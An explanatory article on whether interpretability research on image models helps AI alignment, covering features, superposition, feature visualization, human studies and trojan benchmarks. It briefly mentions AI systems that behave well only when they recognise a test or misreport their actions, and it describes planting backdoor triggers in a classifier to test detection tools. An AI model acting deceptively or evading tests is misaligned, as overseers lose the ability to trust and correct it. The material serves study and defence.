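# Is interpretability research on image models still worthwhile for AI alignment?

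## What is vision interpretability, and what is the dispute about?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Developers choose a network's structure and training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, often without anyone knowing how it does so. Vision interpretability studies what the internal parts of an image-processing network represent and compute. Much of it is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts and the connections between them.

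Mechanistic interpretability began largely with image models. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and most of those who practise mechanistic interpretability have since moved to language models. They disagree about whether studying image models is still worth some of their time.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains *neurons*, small units that multiply their inputs by learned *weights*, add up the products and apply a simple function to the sum. A common rule is

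a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b a learned constant and a the neuron's *activation*. An input with a positive weight pushes the activation up and an input with a negative weight pushes it down. If the sum falls below zero, the activation is zero.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher who earlier led OpenAI's interpretability team, gives the example of a car detector in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. The detector is a single neuron in an image classifier that activates strongly when a car appears in its part of the picture. Neurons in an earlier layer respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights between each of these neurons and the car detector form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position.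 The excitatory weights for windows are at the top of the grid and those for wheels are at the bottom, so a window above a wheel raises the car detector's activation much more than a wheel above a window.

The window, wheel and car features, together with the weights that connect them, form a *circuit*. Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program that never had source code, and the researcher's job to writing something like that source code afterward. Researchers can learn almost nothing from a weight between two neurons until they know what each neuron responds to. If they know that one responds to wheels and the other to cars, they can read the weight as an instruction in the program.

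Identifying the neurons is therefore half the work. One method is *feature visualization*, in which a researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation until a picture emerges. Another is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Olah treats the synthetic pictures like suggestive variable names. They give him some evidence of what a neuron does, but he wants much more before he is confident. For one family of neurons that respond to curves, he and his colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to rebuild all of it by hand.

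### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The car detector is easy to interpret because one neuron corresponds to one feature. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a direction across several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several features.

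A very small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and must store three features: cars, dogs and lettering. It can represent them as three arrows, 120 degrees apart:

car = (1, 0)  dog = (−0.5, 0.87)  lettering = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the current pair of activations by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the results. A picture with only a car gives a reading of 1 for cars and −0.5 for each of the others. The max(0, …) rule turns the negative readings into zeros, leaving only the reading for cars. A picture with both a car and a dog gives 0.5 for each, half of what it should be. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the features seldom occur together. Researchers call such features *sparse*.

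Olah describes experiments in which artificial networks packed in more features as the features became sparser, eventually fitting five into two dimensions. This packing is called superposition, and he finds much more of it in transformers, the design behind language models, than in vision models. He offers sparsity as one reason. An ordinary photograph contains many vertical edges, but his own name might appear once in a hundred million words or word fragments of text.

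A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, simpler network that takes the activations x of the network under study, converts them into a long list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + c)  x̂ = Df + d

In a common version, training adjusts W, D, c and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of D is one entry in a learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. In the two-neuron example, a successful SAE would find three entries, one along each arrow, and one unit would again respond only to cars. Training uses no labels such as "car", so someone still has to inspect what activates each entry and name it. The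 formula also doesn't guarantee that the entries match the units the network actually computes with.

### The kinds of model involved

Olah's car detector comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It is a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image, so a wheel detector works anywhere. The network outputs a score for each category on a fixed list.

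A *vision transformer* (ViT) usually does the same job in another way. Sonia Joseph (2024) describes the steps in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. The network cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also adds an extra item, the class token, which starts with no image content. Layer after layer, components called attention heads move information among the patches and the class token. If one patch shows part of a wheel and another shows part of a window, attention combines that information. The class token accumulates information about the whole image, and the last layer converts it into scores, 1,000 in Joseph's example.

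Joseph also gives an example of *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and checks how the output changes. Patching the class token's values in one attention head changed the network's answer for a picture from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This gives evidence about what causes an answer, which a collection of strongly activating pictures cannot provide alone.

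Language models are transformers too. They process text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learn to predict the next one. Joseph points to two differences that make it harder to transfer methods between text and images. First, attention in a language model runs only backwards, from later tokens to earlier ones, while in a standard ViT it runs in all directions, so the order in which information flows is harder to establish. Second, researchers can use a language model's fixed vocabulary to interpret its internal states, but images have no such vocabulary. For example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

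CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for a picture and its own caption and different for mismatched pairs. The list for a photograph of a parked car ends up close to the list for the words "a parked car". Researchers can therefore compare CLIP's image representations directly with phrases.

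Image generators work in the other direction, from a text prompt to a picture. Most of the well-known ones are *diffusion* models, which start with noise and remove it in one or more steps. The methods described above still apply to their internals. *Painting with concepts*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, focuses on one layer of the generator SDXL-Turbo, where the model determines the overall composition of the image. That layer represents the image as 256 vectors, one for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid.

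A *multimodal* model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes CLIP-like models, text-to-image generators, and models that generate text about images. The last group matters most for alignment, because it includes assistants that can read a screenshot and act on it. These models are usually built by joining an image encoder to a language model. Tong's thesis defence, *Searching for Multimodal Intelligence*, describes vision as "an additional module built on language". Pavlic (2026), in *Toward Multimodal AI*, teaches that once visual information is in a space shared with text, the language model's reasoning machinery applies to it unchanged. Interpretability tools don't appear to carry over as smoothly, since *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a substantial gap between what researchers can explain in language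 models and what they can explain in multimodal ones.

### What alignment researchers want from interpretability

Developers can test how a model behaves, but a good result does not show why it behaved well. A system with an unwanted goal might behave properly whenever it recognises a test, and a dishonest one might misreport what it has done. Alignment researchers hope that looking inside the model will let them detect such a goal or deception, explain how it produces behaviour, and correct it.

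Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to achieve some other concrete aim. The aims they list include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their internal mechanisms, and predicting their behaviour in untested situations. They say the field still needs considerable work before it makes satisfactory progress on most of its goals.

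Olah has a more ambitious target, which he calls a north star and does not think is near. He would like to be able to say that a model will not deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation, because it contains no feature that would take part in doing so deliberately. That argument needs a complete inventory of features. Superposition worries him most, since a feature that is active only on very rare inputs could lie in a direction that no one has examined.

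InceptionV1 sorts images into categories and has no harmful plans for researchers to find. Studying it can therefore help alignment only through methods and general lessons that carry over to more dangerous systems. Image encoders inside multimodal assistants are different, because they are part of systems that can act.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

Advocates of studying image models often say that these models offer better ground truth, meaning an answer that is known independently of the interpretability tool and can be used to check the tool's output. People use the term for at least three situations.

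In the loosest of them, a person can see what a feature responds to. If the hundred photographs that most activate a neuron all show cars, an observer can check the label "car detector" at a glance. But the observer is still guessing at the rule behind the examples, because the same photographs would also fit a neuron that responds to shiny curved metal or to roads.

Researchers can also test an interpretability tool on a network in which they have planted a known mechanism. For example, they could add a small yellow square to every car photograph in a training set, then confirm that the trained network classifies any image with the square as a car. A tool meant to explain the network's classifications should find the square. When asked what a feature is, Olah admits he has no compelling general definition and turns to artificial problems where researchers chose the features in advance. Sharkey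 and colleagues also discuss specially prepared models and benchmarks as ways to validate explanations. Such tests are less realistic, since a planted mechanism may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

Finally, the correct output may be known in advance. An image autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then restores it, should output the picture it started with. In a reply to Joseph's post, one commenter contrasted this with language modelling, where nobody knows the ideal probability for each possible next word. Knowing the right output lets a researcher measure exactly where the model errs. It helps much less in working out how the model produced its output, because an autoencoder could restore a picture of a car perfectly with or without anything resembling a wheel feature.

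Olah uses the phrase in another sense when he compares his work with neuroscience. He means that researchers can read every activation and connection in an artificial network without damaging it. This advantage also applies to language models, so it is no reason to prefer image models.

### The exchange of March 2024

In a post explaining vision transformers, Joseph, a doctoral student at the Mila institute in Montreal, also announced Prisma, a software library for studying them. The discussion beneath the post covers most of the later dispute. She argued that multimodal abilities will be part of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and that building up interpretability research beyond language is therefore "crucial for safety and alignment". One commenter thought such work a reasonable way to diversify but found "crucial" an odd word, because mechanistic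 interpretability had not yet done anything really useful in any domain and the main obstacle was showing that it could work at all. Joseph replied that she mostly agreed and might present the project differently in future. Another commenter argued that some insights may hold for all kinds of network but be easier to discover in image models, which are smaller relative to their abilities, sometimes have known correct outputs, and deal with visual structure that people have few names for. This defence would hold even if every dangerous system worked only in text, provided that the lessons transfer, whereas Joseph's depends on future AI systems handling images in ways that language research will not explain.

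## Does being able to see a feature show what it means?

Supporters of vision interpretability see a large practical advantage in being able to check a label such as "car detector" at a glance. A person can look at whatever a tool finds inside an image model and notice if it is absurd. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months on ten neurons of InceptionV1 and still concluded that they had understood the basics at first glance. In their experience, a researcher can usually identify the main function of a group of neurons from synthetic pictures and a page of photographs.

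If they are right, image models offer a quick and fairly reliable way to check interpretability tools. But a first impression can be wrong, and since 2020 several groups have measured how much people learn from such pictures.

### How feature visualization works

The synthetic pictures come from feature visualization. In symbols, the researcher looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is an image, written as a list of pixel values, and a(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron when the network processes that image. R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The "argmax", x*, is the image that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

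Nobody can try every possible image, so the search climbs in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent. It starts with random noise. The computer runs the image through the network and works out, for each pixel, how much the bracket would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient, written ∇. Every pixel then moves a little in the direction that raises the bracket:

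x ← x + η∇[a(x) − λR(x)]

where η is the step size, and the computer repeats the step many times.

Gradient ascent works on images because a pixel's brightness can change by a small amount. Tokens come from a fixed list, so no word lies a small step away from "car" in the direction of "boat". Researchers can run gradient ascent on the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model, but the result may fall between tokens and not correspond to any readable text.

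*Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that without a penalty, the search produces a kind of optical illusion for neural networks, full of noise and fine patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in real life. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the neuron's activation is a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. The neuron is most active, at 2, when the first pixel is white and the second black. With the penalty R(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² and λ = 1, the best image becomes (1, 0.5), white beside mid-grey, although it activates the neuron only to 1.5. The picture is smoother, but part of what the researcher sees now comes from the penalty.

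The same thing happens with real images. Blurring removes noise but also suppresses genuine edges. Some researchers use a generative model trained on photographs to keep the picture realistic, which makes it hard to tell whether a detail came from the neuron or the generative model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that an optimised picture mixes the feature with the preferences built into R.

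Researchers accept this drawback because photographs show whatever appears alongside a feature as well as what activates it. Many of the photographs that most activate one of the curve neurons contain clocks, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a clock detector. The optimised picture contains a curve and no clock.

Photographs can correct optimised pictures in turn. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose optimised picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The first picture had suggested the wrong label, and the researchers needed two more kinds of image to correct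 it.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The ten neurons described in *Curve Detectors* are in an early layer of the network and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They are the best-documented example of a feature that people can see. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that they detect curves.

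Feature visualization of the neurons reliably produces curves, even when the researchers reward variety in the images, and the photographs that most strongly activate the neurons contain curves at the expected angle. The researchers also rotated photographs. As a curve turned, one neuron's activation fell and the next one's rose, until the family of neurons had covered the full circle.

They then drew their own curves, which let them vary orientation and radius separately. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average. The drawings also revealed that the detectors are fragile, which the photographs had not shown. Barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

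*Curve Detectors* raises a further doubt about all evidence from strongly activating images. A neuron might respond to curves when it activates strongly and to something else when it activates less. To find out, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve, without seeing the activations. The images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves, and those that activated it moderately tended to be flatter or slightly misaligned. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

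They suspect that the remainder is mostly labelling errors and misfires. When they traced the activation back to the previous layer, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not classed as curves. After hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was real. The neuron detected curves better than he did, which is a problem for using human eyesight as the standard.

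The remaining arguments come from the weights. Positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer lie along the shape of the curve, so the researchers could see how the network builds the neuron. Later layers use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but many parts are rotated copies of one another, which reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about fifty.

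In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe a small program they wrote to fill in hand-designed weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. They report that the artificial curve neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. When they replaced InceptionV1's original curve neurons with the artificial ones, the network recovered most of its original performance.

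This is unusually good evidence, and *Zoom In* stops just short of claiming certainty. A rare second trigger remains possible, and the circuit contains many small unexplained weights. But looking at pictures supplied only the hypothesis. The team tested it with the drawings, the weights and the reconstruction, and a person can read weights or replace neurons without recognising anything in a photograph. The work also took months, though the team had first estimated a week.

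Curves are also a favourable case because they are easy to draw, have a name, and are only a few layers from the pixels. *Curve Detectors* describes a neuron one layer further on that looks like another curve detector with some odd secondary behaviour, but the photographs suggest that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The paper treats the choice between "curve" and "tilted circle" as a judgement call. *Zoom In* reports a neuron in a still deeper layer that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visual inspection is good at exposing such mixtures, but it doesn't separate them.

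### Testing whether the pictures help people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) tested whether seeing a feature helps people predict what activates it. Participants studied images that strongly activated one unit of a convolutional network and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. When the images they studied were synthetic feature visualizations, they chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the visualizations carry information about what activates a unit.

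Ordinary photographs that activated the unit helped participants more than synthetic pictures did, and participants who had them answered faster and more confidently. This was true for both experts and lay people, and for units chosen at random or by hand. When participants saw only one synthetic picture, accuracy fell to 65%. Feature visualization had been popular for years by then, and its users had mostly judged it by how convincing the pictures looked.

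Zimmermann and others followed this up in 2021 by asking people which patch of an image most affected a unit's activation. Synthetic pictures are supposed to be most useful for this kind of question, because they separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. The synthetic pictures helped participants only a little, and no more than photographs did.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated Borowski's choice task on a much larger scale. The study tested 767 units in nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks. People scored around 80% for every model when the explanations were photographs. Synthetic pictures were less helpful for every model.

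But the researchers had made the task as easy as they could by having people choose between the most and least activating photographs in the whole of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a second version, run on two of the models, they took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile instead, which still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply for people who had studied photographs and fell almost to chance for people who had studied synthetic pictures.

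Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether units behaved differently at the extreme than just below it, which could have made the change unfair. They found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group. The simpler reading is that people had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images and little more. Cammarata's 800 hand-sorted images were meant to settle this doubt for one curve detector. Almost no other neuron has been examined that way, partly because of the cost. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running their test on each of the roughly seven thousand units in GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000.

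Synthetic pictures can also be unreliable in a way that testing more participants would not reveal. Zimmermann and colleagues cite *Don't trust your eyes*, a paper by Geirhos and others from the same year, which demonstrated that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead. An optimised image is unlike anything in the training data, so a neuron may not respond to it as it does to photographs. A network could process the two through different pathways, and a researcher who relied on the optimised image would then describe the wrong pathway.

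### Pointing and describing

The choice task was flawed because participants could succeed by elimination, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Suppose the images that barely activate a unit all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn. A participant can then choose the other photograph without learning what the unit responds to.

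To measure the effect, they repeated the task for two of Zimmermann's models and replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 62 participants scored 60.0%. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants scored 53.6%. Both scores were statistically well above chance, and the size of the error differed between the models.

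Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to interpret. Subtracting each model's own baseline reverses the order:

ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points
ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

(Colin and colleagues give 27 for the second figure.) The reversal is not firm, because subtraction is only one way to correct for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. As shares of those maximum gains, the scores are nearly equal, at 57.5% and 56.9%. The control experiment therefore removes the reason for believing that the transformer is harder to interpret, but doesn't establish that it is easier. It also shows that a score of 80% on this task reflects less understanding than it appears to.

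Colin and colleagues replaced the choice task with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and tested its dictionary entries rather than single neurons, since a neuron in superposition might be confusing even if the features themselves are clear. To choose the entries, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and picked the three entries that mattered most to the model's classification of it.

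For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, each with a heatmap showing where it responded. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Their localizability score was 50 for clicking a spot of average activation and 100 for clicking the strongest spot. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

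Scoring a description is harder because no answer key exists, so the researchers used two substitutes. "Plausibility" is the similarity that CLIP computes between the description and the most active regions of the nine photographs. Chance level is 0.19. "Agreement" is how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature match.

The study tested six vision transformers. Two had traditional supervised training on images labelled by category. The other four were foundation models, which developers train broadly and reuse for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All were the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller. After quality checks, the analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

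| Model | Type | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

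People did well above chance on every model, so they do learn something from looking at a feature. They did best on ViT-B, and every foundation model scored below it on localizability, plausibility and agreement.

The confidence scores are the most worrying result for anyone who relies on visual checks. Participants felt surest about DINOv2, which other researchers have treated as a reference for interpretable representations, yet it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Participants formed a clear idea of what its features meant and were often wrong. A researcher working alone would have no such scores to check their confidence against.

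How widely a feature responds may be part of the explanation. Features confined to a small region, such as an eye or a patch of texture, were easier to point to and describe. When a feature responds across much of an image, the viewer has to guess what all those regions share, and some obvious object usually seems to fit. Across the six models, the correlation between how confined features were and their localizability was 0.91. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among single neurons, so it may hold for whole models or dictionary features but not for each neuron.

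Some of the gap between models depends on the method used to estimate where a feature responds, which produces the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and its lead over DINOv2 fell from 15 points to about 9. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on CLIP from a different random start, and only about half of the original features reappeared. Restricting the analysis to those features changed the localizability scores by no more than about three points and left both supervised models ahead, so the broad result seems sound, though the exact ranking in the middle of the table seems unreliable.

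### Do features become clearer as models improve?

In 2021 Olah expected interpretability methods to work on much larger models. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood was a 50,000-parameter circuit for detecting curves, while language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters. One of his reasons was that features often seemed to become "crisper" in stronger models. He suggested that a weak model has too few neurons, so it has to entangle unrelated things, and that it may lack the capacity to form the right abstractions at all. He cited experiments by Jacob Hilton in which more varied training data made a model's features easier to interpret.

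In experiments with human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues found that neither larger models nor more training data made single units easier to interpret. Their models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images while others had trained on about one million. Two of the newer designs were harder to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Colin and colleagues avoided the most obvious objection, that neurons are the wrong thing to test, and still found the more broadly trained models harder to understand.

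A few details support Olah's expectation. In the two CLIP models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, units in later layers were clearer than units in earlier ones, a pattern that was much weaker in the same designs trained on less data. In the 2026 study, ViT-B scored almost six points higher on localizability than the smaller ViT-S, but this is weak evidence because they are the only pair in the study that differs mainly in size. Overall, the results count against Olah's expectation for image models of this size. But these networks are all tiny by current standards, and Olah was talking about neural networks in general, so the results leave the question open for large language models.

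Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are unrelated because they found no statistically significant correlation between the two. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. With six models, only a very strong correlation could have been significant. Most of the correlations they report are negative, including one of −0.77 between plausibility and a measure of how well models divide an image into objects. Their results are compatible with no relationship, but also with more capable models being considerably harder to interpret.

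### Looking at images and reading text

This favours language models only if reading passages is a better way to learn what a feature means than looking at images. Researchers check a language feature in much the same way as an image feature. They collect the passages that activate it most, highlight the tokens where it responds, and guess what the passages have in common. Colin and colleagues describe an automated version by Bills and others at OpenAI (2023), who had GPT-4 explain each neuron and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on held-out text.

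Text features can be misread in the same ways. If the top passages for a feature all come from car reviews, the feature might respond to cars, to prices or to the expression of an opinion. The top passages also come from the extreme end of the feature's activation range. Zimmermann's participants did well with images from that end but failed on slightly less extreme ones. People reading the passages could be as confident and as wrong as the people who looked at DINOv2.

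Images have some advantages over text for interpreting features. A person can take in nine photographs much faster than nine paragraphs, and can recognise a visual pattern that has no name. Feature visualization adds a picture that doesn't depend on which photographs are in a dataset. For simple properties such as curvature, researchers can also draw a long series of examples that differ in only one respect.

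For more complicated features, text is easier to control than images. A researcher can change "she parked the car" to "she parked the boat", run the model again and attribute any difference to one word. Replacing a car with a boat in a photograph changes the outline and the colours, and probably means adding water. The trigger is also easier to locate in text. Because attention in a language model runs only backwards, whatever triggers a feature must be at or before the token where the feature activates, whereas in a vision transformer it may be in any patch.

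Zhou and colleagues say that connecting a model's internal units to human concepts, and validating those connections, can be "substantially more challenging" in vision models. Like Joseph, they point to the lack of a fixed vocabulary for images, and they add that meanings overlap in a continuous signal. This continuity makes gradient ascent possible, but it also makes the results harder to interpret.

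The argument is reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues offer it in their introduction and don't test it. Their experiments only compare ways of visualising image features. Colin and colleagues give the argument some indirect support. They say the image models they studied provide no reliable way to judge whether a description fits a feature, so they needed CLIP as an outside judge. But the method of Bills and others also needs an outside judge, GPT-4. A fair comparison would give people the same kind of prediction task for image features and text features, with a baseline for each, and neither group did that.

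What Zhou and colleagues did produce is a better kind of picture. Their method draws images from a diffusion model with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is how likely the image is as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation and β controls how much the activation counts. If β is 1 and two images are equally natural, the one with an activation higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to appear. The method thus produces natural-looking images that also activate the feature, instead of the single most extreme image.

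Four people and two AI systems rated sets of these images for 100 features of a DINOv3 model, without knowing which method had made each set. On a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a meaning, the people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 and 1.95 for two older methods for generating images.

The raters judged clarity, though, and nobody checked whether their descriptions predicted the feature's behaviour on new images. Given the DINOv2 result, a clear impression of a feature is weak evidence that the impression is correct. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a method which favours natural-looking images may miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to. A person would be least likely to guess those patterns.

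## Are image models better and cheaper for testing interpretability tools?

People can feel sure about a feature and still be wrong, so testing an interpretability tool requires cases where the right answer is already known. A model that supplies such cases, called a *testbed*, is worth using if experiments on it are cheap and tools that succeed on it also succeed elsewhere. Advocates of image models say that these models offer more known answers than language models do, at lower cost, but both claims were stronger in 2023 than they are now.

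### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

Researchers can be sure what an interpretability tool should find in a network if they put it there themselves. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with *trojans*, which are rules deliberately trained into a network, such as "if the picture contains a smiley emoji, answer 'bullfrog'".

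They began with a ResNet-50 that could already sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For the emoji trojan, they pasted the emoji at a random place in one of every 3,000 training images, or about 430 of roughly 1.28 million, and changed the label of each to "bullfrog". They blurred the edges of the pasted patch because otherwise the network might have learned to respond to any sharp border. After two more passes through the training data, the network classified 95.8% of test images with the emoji as bullfrogs. With all the trojans in place, its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower than before.

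The benchmark has 12 trojans, four of each type. Patch trojans work like the emoji. Style trojans respond to the look of the whole image, so the model classifies a photograph redrawn in the texture of elephant skin as "ice cream". For natural-feature trojans, the researchers changed only the labels, so they relabeled photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada". These trojans were less reliable, working on 31% to 43% of test images. Some of the patch and style trojans also depend on the subject of the picture. For example, a green star makes the model label a wallet "orangutan" but has no such effect on other objects.

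The researchers first tried 16 *saliency* tools, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's answer. They ran the tools on images containing a trigger patch and checked whether the highlighted area matched the patch's position. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple program that highlights edges. The test was also easy, because someone who already has an image containing the trigger has done most of the work of finding it.

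*Feature synthesis* tools, such as feature visualization, don't need such a picture. They build an image from scratch that pushes the network toward a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested nine of these tools, including two of their own, with 1,000 participants. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, who looked at ten of its pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools.

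With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. No tool helped them with the four style trojans. If people were only guessing on those, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight. The group that saw results from all the tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Feature visualization had mixed results. One common version failed, and pictures of neurons inside the network were less useful than pictures of the output neuron for the target category, perhaps because many neurons help recognise a trigger and each mostly does other things. The strongest tools came mainly from research on fooling networks, which looks for patches that cause wrong answers. All nine tools produce pictures that somebody might find convincing, but the benchmark showed which tools were useful.

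*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that followed. Entrants had to beat 49% on the original trojans and could also try to identify four secret ones. Jieun Yun's team set a new record on the original set. The table gives the five guesses for each secret trigger.

| Entrant and tool | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
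|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moore and others, FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| Yun and others, RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Some of the wrong guesses were objects related to the target category. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag. In these cases the tool probably picked up the category's ordinary appearance and missed the planted rule.

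Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs avoided this by working with words. It learns a translation from CLIP's representations into those of the network under test, so that a word such as "spoon" becomes a direction v inside that network. It then computes

sensitivity = v · ∇(score for "lawn mower")

which measures how much the "lawn mower" score would rise if the network's activations moved slightly in the spoon direction. Doing the same on an ordinary ImageNet network removes words that any classifier would associate with lawn mowers, such as "grass". The words that matter only to the altered network are the suspects.

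Yun's team also compared the altered network with a clean one, so both entries that found all four secrets had help that an auditor would often lack. A developer who suspects a flaw in a new model seldom has a copy without it. *TextCAVs* (2024) later studied an ordinary ResNet-50 with no planted rule, but could show only that the resulting explanations seemed reasonable.

Style trojans remained unsolved. According to the benchmark paper, planted triggers also tend to create unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural faults. A poor score is therefore stronger evidence against a tool than a good score is in its favor, although 12 triggers and a multiple-choice survey provide limited evidence either way.

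### Scoring units against labelled regions

Planting a trigger tests whether a tool can find one rule, while an older method uses labelled images to score every unit in a network. *Network Dissection* (David Bau and colleagues, 2017) used Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels of colours, textures, objects and scenes. Each unit in a convolutional network produces a map of where in the image it is active, and the method checks how well that map matches each labelled concept.

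The measure is *intersection over union*:

IoU = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

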